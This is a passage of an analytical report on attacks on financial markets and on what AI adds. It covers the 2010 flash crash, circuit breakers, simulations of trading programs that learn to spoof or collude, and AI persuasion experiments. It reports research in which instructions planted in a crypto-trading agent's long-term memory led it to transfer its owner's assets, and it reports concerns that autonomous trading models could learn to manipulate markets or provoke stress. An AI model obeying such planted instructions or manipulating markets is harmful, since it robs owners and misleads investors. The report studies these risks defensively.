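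The criminal complaint reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* alleges that Sarao added to an imbalance between sell and buy orders, and that this imbalance was one of several causes of the crash. Lofchie, in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, notes that the regulator's case drew on an analysis by Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at Berkeley. On this theory, the false orders made selling pressure look heavier than it was, and real buyers withdrew. The timing of the cancellation does not refute this, because buyers who had already left might not have come back within a minute.

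Aldrich and colleagues tested the theory on complete order-book data from 34 days. They estimated how much the price moved in the five seconds after 2,400 extra sell contracts, a typical amount for Sarao, appeared at the distance he usually chose. The estimated effect was at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The E-mini fell about 500 basis points before the pause, about 37,000 times as much. When they excluded the day of the crash, the effect was not statistically significant.

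The result from Aldrich and colleagues makes it very unlikely that Sarao's orders pushed the price down directly. It is weaker evidence about whether they helped scare buyers away, because an average over mostly ordinary days could miss an effect that appears only in a nervous market after hours of false orders. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. But Sarao admitted to manipulating the price on at least 12 days over four years, and to tens of thousands of attempts, and there was no comparable crash on the other days. His orders could at most have contributed to a crash that also needed thin liquidity and a very large, badly executed sale.

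The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that the trader faced 22 counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. The judge gave him a year of home detention, on top of four months he had already spent in jail, after he helped prosecutors identify other cheats. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* noted at the time that people were still arguing about how much he had contributed to the crash.

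### Manipulation and destabilisation

Sarao was manipulating the market by deceiving other traders for profit. A manipulator wants small, brief price movements that he can trade on repeatedly. A crash is usually bad for him because it attracts investigators and may leave nobody to trade with.

Someone who wants to destabilise a market wants the damage itself. A government at war, for example, might try to wipe out an enemy's savings without caring whether its own trades made money. Ordinarily, the expense of reckless selling helps protect the market. In the order-book example, the hurried seller received $24,400 less for her 3,500 shares when the book was thin. A manipulator would try to avoid that loss, but a destabiliser might accept it as the cost of the attack.

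An attacker would need enough money to cover a deposit and any trading losses. *How the Biggest E-Mini Futures Trade of 2016 Sent the Market Soaring* says that a $1.8 billion trade in E-mini futures required an initial deposit of about $83 million. At that rate, a sale as big as the one in 2010 would require roughly $190 million. If the attacker sold at an average of 3% below the level to which prices then recovered, he would lose about $123 million. Many states could afford this, but few terrorist groups could, and a broker would probably ask an unfamiliar customer where the money came from. The sale might still fail to cause a crash, because the market in 2010 was unusually thin.

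Alternatively, an insider at a trading firm, or an intruder in its network, could use the firm's systems to send orders that the firm would have to pay for. Someone could also bet on a fall in prices and then try to cause it, to profit as well as do damage. But the bet would leave a record for investigators, and the exchange might cancel the trades.

### Knight Capital

One trading firm's systems can do a lot of harm even without an attacker. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a market maker in New Jersey, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes.

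Knight Capital's software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, according to the SEC. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* traces the problem to a section of code that engineers moved in 2005 and a botched update in 2012.

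Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. The SEC also found that the firm had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving its system with those coming in. Such a check would probably have caught the fault very quickly.

The losses nearly bankrupted Knight before a group of investors rescued it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The prices of more than 140 shares moved wildly, but the market as a whole did not crash. One likely reason is that the software bought and sold on about the same scale, so it pushed some shares up and others down. The absence of a crash is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if someone deliberately misused a large firm's systems.

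### Circuit breakers and price bands

Circuit breakers are rules that halt trading when prices move by a set amount. American exchanges introduced them after the Dow fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains today's rules, which depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All trading in shares stops for at least 15 minutes |
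| 13% | It stops again for at least 15 minutes |
| 20% | It stops for the rest of the day |

The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. The New York Stock Exchange scheduled a test of the system for April 2026, according to its *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026).

Single shares have their own limits under the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) plan. Shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies the limit is 10%, and limits are wider for very cheap shares and for larger companies near the end of the day. If the best price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 such pauses in 2025, about 43 per trading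 day, mostly in smaller companies.

In the order-book example, a 5% band would stop the hurried sale at $95. The seller would sell 1,200 shares, and the other 2,300 would wait while buyers decided whether to buy at $95. In 2010 the bands would have prevented anyone from buying Accenture for a cent. Today's rules would also have halted the whole market, because the S&P 500 fell by more than 7%. Schapiro testified that the fall was too small to trigger the looser rules in force at the time.

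These measures work best against crashes that start with a mistake or a temporary shortage of buyers. They give people time to check whether anything bad has happened, and give market makers time to return. They are less effective against a slower fall, because the bands follow the average price down. A halt can also worsen a fall if traders expect it and hurry to sell first. Chinese regulators withdrew a new market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after four trading days, because they feared it was having this effect.

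The LULD bands do not cover options, and so far they have applied only during the regular trading day. American exchanges expected to begin overnight share trading on 6 December 2026, according to a filing by participants in the LULD Plan. *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* quotes their warning that the risk of something like the flash crash may be greater at night. In August, the SEC approved temporary overnight bands in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Index futures already have a 7% limit outside normal American hours, as NBC Miami explains.

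Crypto assets such as bitcoin trade day and night on exchanges around the world, and no common rule can halt them all. Many exchanges let customers borrow heavily, then automatically sell those customers' holdings if the price falls too far, much like the lender in the earlier example but without telephoning first. One exchange can stop trading, but its customers may then sell other assets or sell elsewhere. The same problem affects currencies and many bonds, which people trade directly with banks and dealers in several countries.

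A halt also cannot restore confidence. ConvexTrade's *What Are Circuit Breakers in Markets* lists market-wide halts on 9, 12 and 16 March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic frightened investors. Prices kept falling until 23 March. The circuit breakers had worked as intended, but investors who read the news during the pauses found good reasons to keep selling.

### Why prices came back in 2010, and when they might not

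Prices recovered in 2010 because American companies were worth about as much at 3:00 p.m. as at 2:30. Investors who looked at company earnings could see that shares had become cheap, and many had money to buy them. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which the likelihood of a crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders to these slower investors. *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, in Nautilus, compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant because both are complex and one part quickly affects another. The comparison helps explain how a modest cause can have a large effect, but not why the effect would last.

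A rebound does not help the investor whose lender forced her to sell at $83, even if the price is back at $100 ten minutes later. One person's loss affects few other people, but a bank or a large fund that loses money this way may be unable to repay others, who then have to sell too. A crash that began without bad news can thus create some, which then justifies lower prices. This is more likely the longer the fall lasts and the more its victims have borrowed.

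Buyers also have good reason to wait, however cheap shares look, if they cannot tell which prices are current, which trades will stand or who owns what. The damage from an attack that corrupted a market's data or ownership records might last longer than the damage from one that only pushed prices down. Exchanges keep backup records for such cases, as do clearing houses, which make sure both sides of a trade get what they agreed. But checking those records could take days, and borrowers might have debts due in the meantime.

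A crash is most likely to last when it coincides with real trouble, such as a war or a failing bank, because buyers cannot easily tell how much of the fall the attacker caused and how much the news justifies. Governments can still respond. After the 1987 crash, which did not reverse the same day, the Federal Reserve promised to supply banks with cash. The Dow took about two years to regain its earlier peak, and no depression followed.

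## What AI adds to an attack on markets

Navinder Sarao, who spoofed the American futures market for years, chose to deceive other traders and used a program built to do it. Many trading programs now learn part of their work from data, and such a program could learn to spoof without anyone choosing this. AI could also lead many investors to sell at the same moment, give outsiders new ways to mislead the programs that read news and prices, and make convincing false news cheaper to produce. The evidence for learned manipulation and simultaneous selling comes mostly from simulations. False news has moved real markets several times, but the biggest swings did not depend on AI-made forgeries.

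### Programs that learn to manipulate or collude

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, gets a numerical reward for each result and comes to favour the actions that have earned the most. A trading program's reward is usually profit or low cost. Unless its designers add something more, the reward does not distinguish honest ways of making money from forbidden ones.

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch market regulator AFM, explains how this could lead to order spoofing. A program with shares to sell may learn that first placing buy orders attracts other buyers and gets it a better price. It then repeats the tactic because it worked, without any intent to mislead. Designers can add a penalty for this behaviour, but the AFM warns that the penalty may not remove it entirely and that later training can weaken the effect. The AFM gives this as an illustration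 and cites no case from a live exchange.

The evidence is better for collusion, in which traders hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market with two learning programs. In every round, both programs receive the asset's true value, and each places an order without seeing the other's. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a group of investors buys more whenever the price falls below its usual level. A market maker sees the combined orders and sets the price. The two programs cannot communicate, and they store only the previous round's price and value.

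Both programs can earn more by holding back, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each 1,000 shares the programs buy raise the price by $1. If each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8, leaving a profit of $4 a share, or $16,000 each. That is the competitive result, because neither can do better by changing its own order alone. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. But either could then cheat by buying 4,500, which would earn it $20,250 and leave the other with $13,500. Human traders usually need an agreement, or at least some communication, to resist that temptation.

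The programs learned to resist it without either. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each kind of market, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. In a market with little random trading, the programs captured on average about three quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make, earning about 10% more than they would have by competing.

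The two programs had learned a response to price moves that works like a threat. When the researchers pushed the price well away from its usual level, both programs traded aggressively for about two rounds, which cost them both money, and then returned to smaller orders. A program that cheated would move the price in the same way and so would soon lose what it had gained.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs learned no such threat, but they still earned more than competitors would. Random trades sometimes move the price the wrong way and make a large order lose a lot of money. The program then stops placing large orders, so it never corrects its low estimate of what they earn. After a lucky gain, it repeats the order and its estimate gradually comes down. Both programs therefore end up trading too cautiously, which happens to be profitable for both. Dou and colleagues call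 this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, which matters here because two programs that become cautious by accident are not a case of malicious use. Other investors still lose money, though, and in the simulations this behavior also made prices less accurate and reduced liquidity.

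It is unclear how easily such collusion would arise in a real market. The sessions took between 20 million and about 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second, even 20 million would take more than three years of ordinary trading days, and no market stays the same for that long. Trading firms can train their programs in simulations first, but the result depends on how similar the firms' simulations and programs are. Dou and colleagues gave both programs the same algorithm and settings, which makes collusion easier, though they say collusion does not strictly require it.

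Collusion like this would not cause a crash by itself, since the programs trade less than they would if they competed. But it could make an attack cheaper by reducing liquidity. The AFM also fears that learning programs may get better at recognising a pension fund's large order and buying just ahead of it, so that the fund pays more. If large investors respond by trading privately, fewer orders will be left on the public exchanges to absorb a shock, which could also make an attack cheaper.

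The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a more direct danger, that a trading model with enough autonomy might learn that it makes more money in periods of stress and then act to make such periods more likely. This is plausible for a firm that profits from volatile prices, but nobody has shown a program doing it in a real market. The model would also need enough money to create the stress. Real crises happen only once in several years, so it would have little to learn from unless its owner trained it on simulated ones.

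A malicious owner might reward a program for how far a simulated market falls, then use what it has learned on a real one. That owner would intend the harm from the start. Intent would be much harder to prove against an owner who rewarded only profit and did not ask where it came from. Under the test applied earlier to the reckless trader, the second owner would be guilty of malicious use only if the plan depended on other people's losses or mistakes.

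Programs seem to have this much freedom in few markets so far. The Bank of England found in April 2025 that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely deployed, and a year later the AFM wrote that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and usually still needed human approval. Other uses of AI are common, and in a Dutch survey of 323 financial institutions, described in Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026), 53% already used AI or intended to within a year.

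### Many investors leaving at once

A market can set sensible prices even if every trader makes small mistakes, as long as those mistakes are independent and roughly cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research, points out that this may fail when traders use programs trained on similar data or running on the same model, because the programs may all make the same mistake. The Bank of England similarly worries that firms relying on the same few models may hold similar investments and sell them together under stress, even if each firm manages its own risks well.

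*Ex Machina*, a May 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested how AI investors behave when each has a reason to leave before the others. In the simulated fund, 30 of the 50 investors must each decide whether to take out $1 now or stay. For every dollar it pays out early, the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets, and those who stay bear the loss. Their eventual payout also depends on the strength of the fund's investments, which the researchers varied from 0.4 to 1.

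At a strength of 0.6, an investor who stays gets $1.20 if everyone else stays too, $1 if 20 others leave, and about 79 cents if all 29 others leave. Her best choice therefore depends on what she expects the others to do. Whatever they do, she should leave if the strength is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77. Between those values, everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, so a fund that would otherwise survive can collapse because its investors expect it to, as happens to banks in a bank run.

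Anand and colleagues first gave the decision to programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that Dou and colleagues also used. After 500,000 practice rounds, all 30 programs left when the fund's strength was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above that.

The researchers then gave the problem to 30 separately run copies of R1, a language model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. These agents reason from a written description and do not practise. They made the right choice when it did not depend on what the others did. In the middle range they split, although all had received the same description. Their written reasoning showed that they split because some expected the others to stay, since that was best for everybody, some assumed that each of the others was equally likely to stay or leave, and some avoided the worst possible result.

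The two kinds of AI differed more when the fund could fail outright. In this version, a fund with a strength of 0.8 had an 80% chance of doubling the investors' money and a 20% chance of losing all of it. The average payoff from staying was unchanged, and the language-model agents hardly changed their decisions. The Q-learning programs, however, left together at any strength up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

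A rough calculation shows how this happens. At a strength of 0.8, staying is worth $1.60 on average if everyone stays. Each time a program stays, it replaces a tenth of its estimate of that value with the latest result, so a failure that pays nothing cuts the estimate by 10%. Five failures in a row would take it from $1.60 to about 94 cents, less than the certain dollar for leaving. The chance of five in a row is only about one in 3,000, but over a long training it is almost certain to happen at some point. After that, the program stays only when it picks an action at random, which it does less and less often, so it has little chance to correct its estimate. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. When investors in a failed fund got back 75 cents instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged,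 the programs no longer left funds in which staying was clearly better.

An attacker could exploit programs that all switch from staying to leaving at the same point. If most of a fund's investors used the Q-learning programs, the attacker would only have to make conditions look slightly worse, say 0.55 instead of 0.57, and all of those investors would leave. Both attackers and regulators would find the language-model agents harder to predict.

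That changed when each language-model agent received its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's strength. The agents all reasoned that the others would leave if their readings were below a certain threshold, and they applied the same rule themselves. In one trial, with the fund's strength at 0.55, the 16 agents with readings below the threshold left and the other 14 stayed. Someone who could lower all the readings slightly might have made nearly all the agents leave.

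The experiment had only one fund and one type of AI at a time, with no human investors, trading halts or central bank. R1 is also an older model, and current ones may reason differently. The general finding that the type of AI investors use can decide whether a weak fund survives seems most likely to carry over. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on which types firms use, since a stress test that treats all AI alike would miss this effect. They also recommend keeping safeguards that work regardless of the type of AI, such as circuit breakers.

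### Misleading the programs

An attacker could cause a trading program to make mistakes by poisoning the data it learns from, or by feeding it false information once it is in use. The AFM expects both methods to become more tempting as trading models take in social media posts, satellite pictures and other material that nobody checks as carefully as a company's accounts. It cites an analysis of 680 million citations by AI systems, which found that the search tool Perplexity drew more than 6% of its citations from the discussion site Reddit. False posts on a widely read forum could therefore reach trading programs through another company's AI, without the attacker needing access to the trading firm's systems.

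In some of the newest experiments, researchers attacked AI agents that trade crypto assets on their own. According to the AFM, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the messages, logs or data feeds that such an agent stores as its long-term memory. The agent later treated these instructions as part of its own history and could transfer its owner's assets to someone else, as though that served its original goals. A false memory can influence an agent's decisions long after the attacker has gone, whereas an ordinary malicious instruction affects only one conversation.

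These experiments are good evidence that someone could rob the owner of such an agent, but much weaker evidence that someone could cause a crash. Crypto transfers usually can't be reversed, whereas exchanges can cancel share trades, and an agent that trades shares has to go through a broker, who can limit its orders. To move a whole market, an attacker would have to mislead many agents at about the same time, and those agents would need permission to trade large sums without asking their owners. The attacker's most useful target would be a source that many agents read.

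The wording of even accurate information can change its effect. Anand and colleagues repeated their experiment with a description that left out the fund and the investors and referred only to "Action A" and "Action B". The payoffs were the same, but fewer of the language-model agents chose the equivalent of leaving. The researchers suspect that talk of money brings out a caution the model acquired in training. A third description, which told the story in ordinary language without equations, made no clear difference.

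So wording matters, but it is hard to predict which wording will have an effect. An attacker would have to experiment on the target model, and could do that in private if it was an open-weight model like R1. The attacker would still not know what other information a trading firm gives its copy of the model, or what limits the firm has set.

Trading programs also take in prices and orders, which spoofers like Sarao falsified long before traders used language models. Newer programs may be easier or harder to fool this way.

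### False news

False news has misled markets several times in recent years. In April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. In May 2023 accounts that looked like news services spread a fake picture, apparently made with AI, of smoke rising beside the Pentagon.

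The false headline of April 2025 seems to have been an honest mistake. Share prices were falling sharply because of President Donald Trump's new tariffs when a garbled account of a television interview turned into a report that he was considering a 90-day pause in them. The AFM traces the market's reaction to a post by an account with just over 1,100 followers.

Sun Zheyuan, an investor in China, deliberately spread false information to make money. He used AI tools to write and publish false articles about the production of soda ash, a raw material for glass, and traded in soda ash futures, according to OECD's *Investor Fined for Using AI to Spread False Market Information* (2026). iTiger reports that the securities regulator in Sichuan province confiscated his gains of 85,028.85 yuan (about $12,000) and fined him 400,000 yuan.

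| Case | Effect | Duration | AI-made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press hack, 2013 | American shares fell by almost 1%, briefly erasing about $136 billion | Minutes | No |
| Pentagon picture, 2023 | The S&P 500 slipped by about 0.3% | Minutes | Apparently |
| Tariff-pause headline, 2025 | The S&P 500 went from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, then lost the gain | Minutes | No sign of it |
| Soda ash articles, 2026 | Gains of about 85,000 yuan for one trader | Not reported | Yes |

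The two false reports that moved prices most owed little or nothing to AI. In 2013, hackers took over the account of a news agency that traders trusted. The tariff headline appeared when investors were desperate for good news, and it was plausible. Trump did announce a 90-day pause two days later. By contrast, anyone near the Pentagon could see that what the fake picture showed was untrue. A believable source and a nervous market seem to matter more than the quality of the forgery, and AI helps most with the forgery. It could also help an attacker gain a believable source by breaking into a news agency's account.

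The AFM presents the tariff headline as an example of trading models reacting together to a false report. The models probably did react together, but television channels and human traders also repeated the claim, and nobody has published an account of how much of the swing came from trading programs.

Sun's small profit is a poor guide to how much harm someone else could do. He wanted to make money on one commodity without attracting attention, whereas someone who wanted to do damage would choose a bigger target and would not need a profit. Investigators also solved his case, and a more careful manipulator might go undetected. China's securities regulator handled 19 cases of manipulation through false information in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *CSRC* (2026), but the figure does not show how many involved AI. Sun's case suggests that one person with ordinary tools can now fill several websites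 with plausible articles about an obscure industry, where few readers know enough to doubt them.

The quick corrections are stronger evidence, but only for lies that can be refuted quickly. The White House could say within minutes that nobody had been hurt, and investors believed it. A forged document showing that a large company had hidden its debts would be harder to refute, because auditors might need weeks to examine the accounts. Meanwhile, some investors would reasonably sell because they could not rule the story out.

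### Rumours about banks

A false story that a bank is failing can come true if enough customers withdraw their money. Banks lend out most of what their customers deposit, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone on the same day. If it has to sell investments quickly to raise cash, it gets less for them and may become unable to repay its customers.

Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, lost $42 billion of deposits on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of the total, and regulators closed it the next day. Customers had reason to worry because the bank had just announced large losses on its bonds, but messages among investors and company founders helped spread the fear, and people could withdraw their money on phones and computers without queuing. In May 2019, false WhatsApp messages claimed that Metro Bank in Britain was about to fail, and customers queued at some branches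 to collect their money and valuables. The bank denied the story and survived.

The fund experiment helps explain the difference. If a bank is strong enough, its customers do best by keeping their money in it even if others panic. If it is very weak, they will withdraw even without a rumour. A rumour is most dangerous to a bank in between. It can convince customers that the bank is weak or that other customers are about to withdraw. The second belief is harder to counter, because a customer who knows that the story is false may still think it wise to withdraw before those who believe it.

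AI could make both kinds of rumour cheaper to produce. One person could generate a leaked memo, a recording of a worried executive and pictures of queues outside a dozen branches, and post them from hundreds of accounts posing as customers. If people also let AI agents manage their savings, the agents might move the money before anyone had read the bank's denial. The danger would be greatest if the agents all had the same threshold for acting, like the Q-learning programs. But no publicly known bank failure has resulted from an AI-made rumour, and most savers do not yet let agents move their money.

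Governments also have better defences against bank runs than against most other panics. Deposit insurance means that most households lose nothing if their bank fails, so they have little reason to rush to withdraw their money. But many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers were companies with far more in their accounts than the insurance covered. A central bank can lend to a sound bank until the panic ends, and the US government guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits within days of its failure. An attacker would probably do more damage by choosing a bank that already had losses and many uninsured customers, but it would then be hard to tell how much of the failure the attack caused.

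### Attackers and supervisors

Jon Danielsson, an economist who studies financial crises at the London School of Economics, argues that AI favours attackers. A criminal, terrorist or hostile state has to find only one weakness, while the authorities have to monitor the whole financial system, which takes far more computation. Anand and colleagues list "optimization against the system" among the dangers that Danielsson and his co-authors identified in 2022. He had argued earlier that a cyberattack would probably cause a general crisis only if it struck when the system was already fragile. An AI that followed markets continuously might help an attacker choose that moment. In later work with Andreas Uthemann, Danielsson argues that fast AI systems drawing on the same data could make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt, leaving the authorities less time to respond.

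His argument is strong on finding a weakness but less so on exploiting it, which would still require money, access to a firm's systems or an audience that believed the attacker. Most outsiders see only anonymous prices and orders, but an exchange can tell which firm placed each order, and a central bank can ask banks in confidence what they own and owe. If supervisors use AI to analyse that information, they may find some weaknesses before an attacker does. They can then make banks hold more cash or borrow less, which protects against both deliberate and accidental shocks.

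Market surveillance catches manipulators, but often slowly. In June 2026, the SEC (2026) filed a complaint accusing Mingran Wang, a day trader in California, of making more than $1.3 million by spoofing over 150 thinly traded securities between October 2021 and at least November 2024. He settled the case. An investigation that takes years may deter someone who wants to keep his profits, but it would not stop a crash that lasts ten minutes, and a foreign government might not fear it. The AFM adds that learning programs could make manipulation harder to detect by varying their timing or spreading their orders over several exchanges.

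The Dutch regulator, the AFM, has begun to tighten its supervision of algorithmic trading. Firms that trade by algorithm must assess their systems every year, and in 2026 the AFM told them to focus partly on AI, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026). The regulator also proposes that a named person or company should answer for every AI agent able to place orders, and for any agents which that agent creates. It wants firms to test whether their models would react to stress in the same way as other firms' models. That would be difficult for one firm to do alone, since it cannot see its rivals' models.

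PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports that the Bank is studying how AI could affect markets and financial stability in a range of scenarios. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, concludes that recent advances in AI have already increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and failures of computer systems. This judgement is firmer than the Bank's warning a year earlier that models might learn to profit from stress. It also fits the evidence better, because AI agents have broken into many real networks, but no public investigation has blamed a market crisis on AI.

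No such crisis has happened, but this is only weak evidence that autonomous trading agents are unlikely to cause one, because few firms have given them much freedom. It is stronger evidence that false headlines are unlikely to cause one, because trading programs have been reacting to them for well over a decade.

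## What fitting a message to its recipient adds

A false headline reaches every trader in the same words, but someone who wants to turn neighbours against each other might write to each of them separately, as in the invented case of the missing child. Several large experiments have tested how much better messages tailored to each recipient work than one good message sent to everybody.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person sharing it knows that. Disinformation is false information spread to deceive. If a militant makes up a story about the child and a worried grandmother forwards it, he is spreading disinformation and she is spreading misinformation. Most experimenters use "persuasion" broadly, to mean changing what people think or do by communicating with them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses the word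 more narrowly, for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and calls it manipulation when the speaker deceives them. The experiments mostly measure how far opinions move, whether through persuasion in this narrower sense or through manipulation.

Microtargeting means sending different people different messages, chosen using data about each of them. Political campaigns have done this for years with a few messages for a few groups. Writing a new message for every person was too expensive until language models arrived, as Simon and Altay (2025) explain in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a sceptical review for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

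AI could improve a message's quality, fit it better to the recipient, or let an attacker send more copies. Simon and Altay treat these effects separately, which is useful because an attacker can have one without the others. A model that writes excellent arguments would help even an attacker who sends the same text to a whole country. A spammer with a cheap model can send ten million messages that are neither good nor fitted to their recipients.

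### Measuring the gain from targeting

The gain from targeting is the effect of the fitted messages minus the effect of the best single message sent to everyone. Suppose an attacker wants a million people, half of them parents, to believe that the police are hiding something. He has one message about schools and another about crime. These are the shares of each group that each message would convince.

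| Recipients | Message about schools | Message about crime |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 parents | 8% | 3% |
| 500,000 others | 2% | 4% |

If everyone gets the same message, the one about schools convinces 50,000 people, or 5%, and the one about crime convinces 35,000. Sending the schools message to parents and the crime message to everybody else convinces 60,000, or 6%, so targeting adds 10,000 people compared with sending everyone the schools message.

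Other comparisons make targeting look much more effective. A consultant selling the service might credit targeting with all 60,000 people convinced. An experimenter might compare the fitted messages with badly fitted ones, where parents read about crime and the others read about schools. The badly fitted messages convince 25,000 people, so targeting would seem to have added 35,000.

The gain exists only because the two groups respond best to different messages. If the message about schools worked better on both, the attacker would not need his data. Errors in the data also reduce the gain. If his list misclassified 20% of each group, the gain would fall from 10,000 people to 3,000, and if it misclassified more than about 29%, he would do better to send everyone the message about schools.

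### Experiments with fitted messages

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran an early test that used the right comparison. Participants gave details such as their age and political party. GPT-4 then immediately wrote some of them a message fitted to their real details and others a message fitted to false details. A third group got the best single message GPT-4 could write for everyone, and a control group got no persuasive message. Each message was about 200 words long and addressed one of four policy issues.

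The fitted messages moved opinion by 4.83 points on average, the single message by 6.20 and the wrongly fitted ones by 3.12. The fitted messages did not differ significantly from either alternative. Using more personal details did not noticeably help.

On support for NATO, whether targeting appeared to help depended on the comparison. Correctly fitted messages moved opinion by 5.62 points, more than wrongly fitted ones (0.96) but less than the single message (8.37).

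In principle, fitting a message to its recipient should work at least as well as sending everyone the best single message, because a perfect targeter could send that message to anyone for whom nothing better exists. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, makes a similar point and suggests asking which kind of personalisation works best, and by how much. GPT-4 was evidently not a perfect targeter, and Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that it may have modelled particular groups' beliefs poorly or relied on stereotypes that put real members off.

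One debate experiment seemed to show that personalisation makes arguments more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had participants debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents personal information about the participant. With that information, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would move towards its side by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had none. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time. Human debaters did not measurably benefit from the same kind of information.

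That result mixes the effect of using an AI with the effect of fitting the argument. The gain from fitting is the difference between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error. The estimated gain in the odds is 48.7%, with plausible values ranging from a slight decrease to more than a doubling. The experiment had too few people in each group to determine whether fitting the argument helps.

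*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for fitted messages over a generic one. The best estimate comes from a far larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. The simplest was to tell the model how strongly the person agreed with a statement and how they had explained that view. Another was to train models on conversations labelled with such details and nine further facts, such as age and party. The third was to use the details to choose the most promising of several replies.

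Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), and no method added more than 1 point. Across a million people, that average is equivalent to moving 4,300 of them from one end of the scale to the other. The gain is real but small compared with the effect of the conversations themselves, which often moved opinion by about 10 points.

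### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested political advertisements fitted to people's personalities and found signs that the fitting helped. But Simon and Altay point out that studies of this kind ask people how persuasive they find a message, and people rate messages they already agree with highly. Studies that measure people's opinions after they see the message find much smaller effects.

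Studies also differ in the personal data they use to tailor messages. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple facts such as age, when rich psychological profiles might have worked better. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that other methods might succeed, but answer that real campaigns have simple facts to work with. Earlier work by Ben Tappin and others found that messages chosen by demographic and political traits were more persuasive, but only on some issues, and using more than a few traits added little.

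Simon and Altay list privacy law among the obstacles to personalisation, and campaigns mostly obey it. An attacker with a stolen customer database would ignore it. He might not even need the database, since they also cite experiments in which GPT-4 guessed people's location and occupation from their Reddit posts. But his data would still be patchy and out of date, and the example of the two messages shows how quickly errors cancel the gain from personalisation.

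The effect of fitting a message to its recipient is harder to isolate in conversation, because people reveal things about themselves as they talk. Someone who tells a chatbot that her brother lost his job when a refinery closed has given it better material than a database would, and even a model with no file on her can respond to it. This may be one reason extra data added so little in the 2025 experiments. It may also help explain why GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and GPT-4.5 52% more. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, so the benefit probably depends on the model and its instructions.

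All of these experiments used arguments about policy. Nobody has measured the gain from fitting a frightening rumour to its reader. It could well be larger than the gain for policy arguments, because a rumour is easier to make local than an argument about NATO. A sender who knows only where you live can spread a rumour about a child at your daughter's school, which would concern you more than one about a distant school.

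### Where the persuasive power comes from

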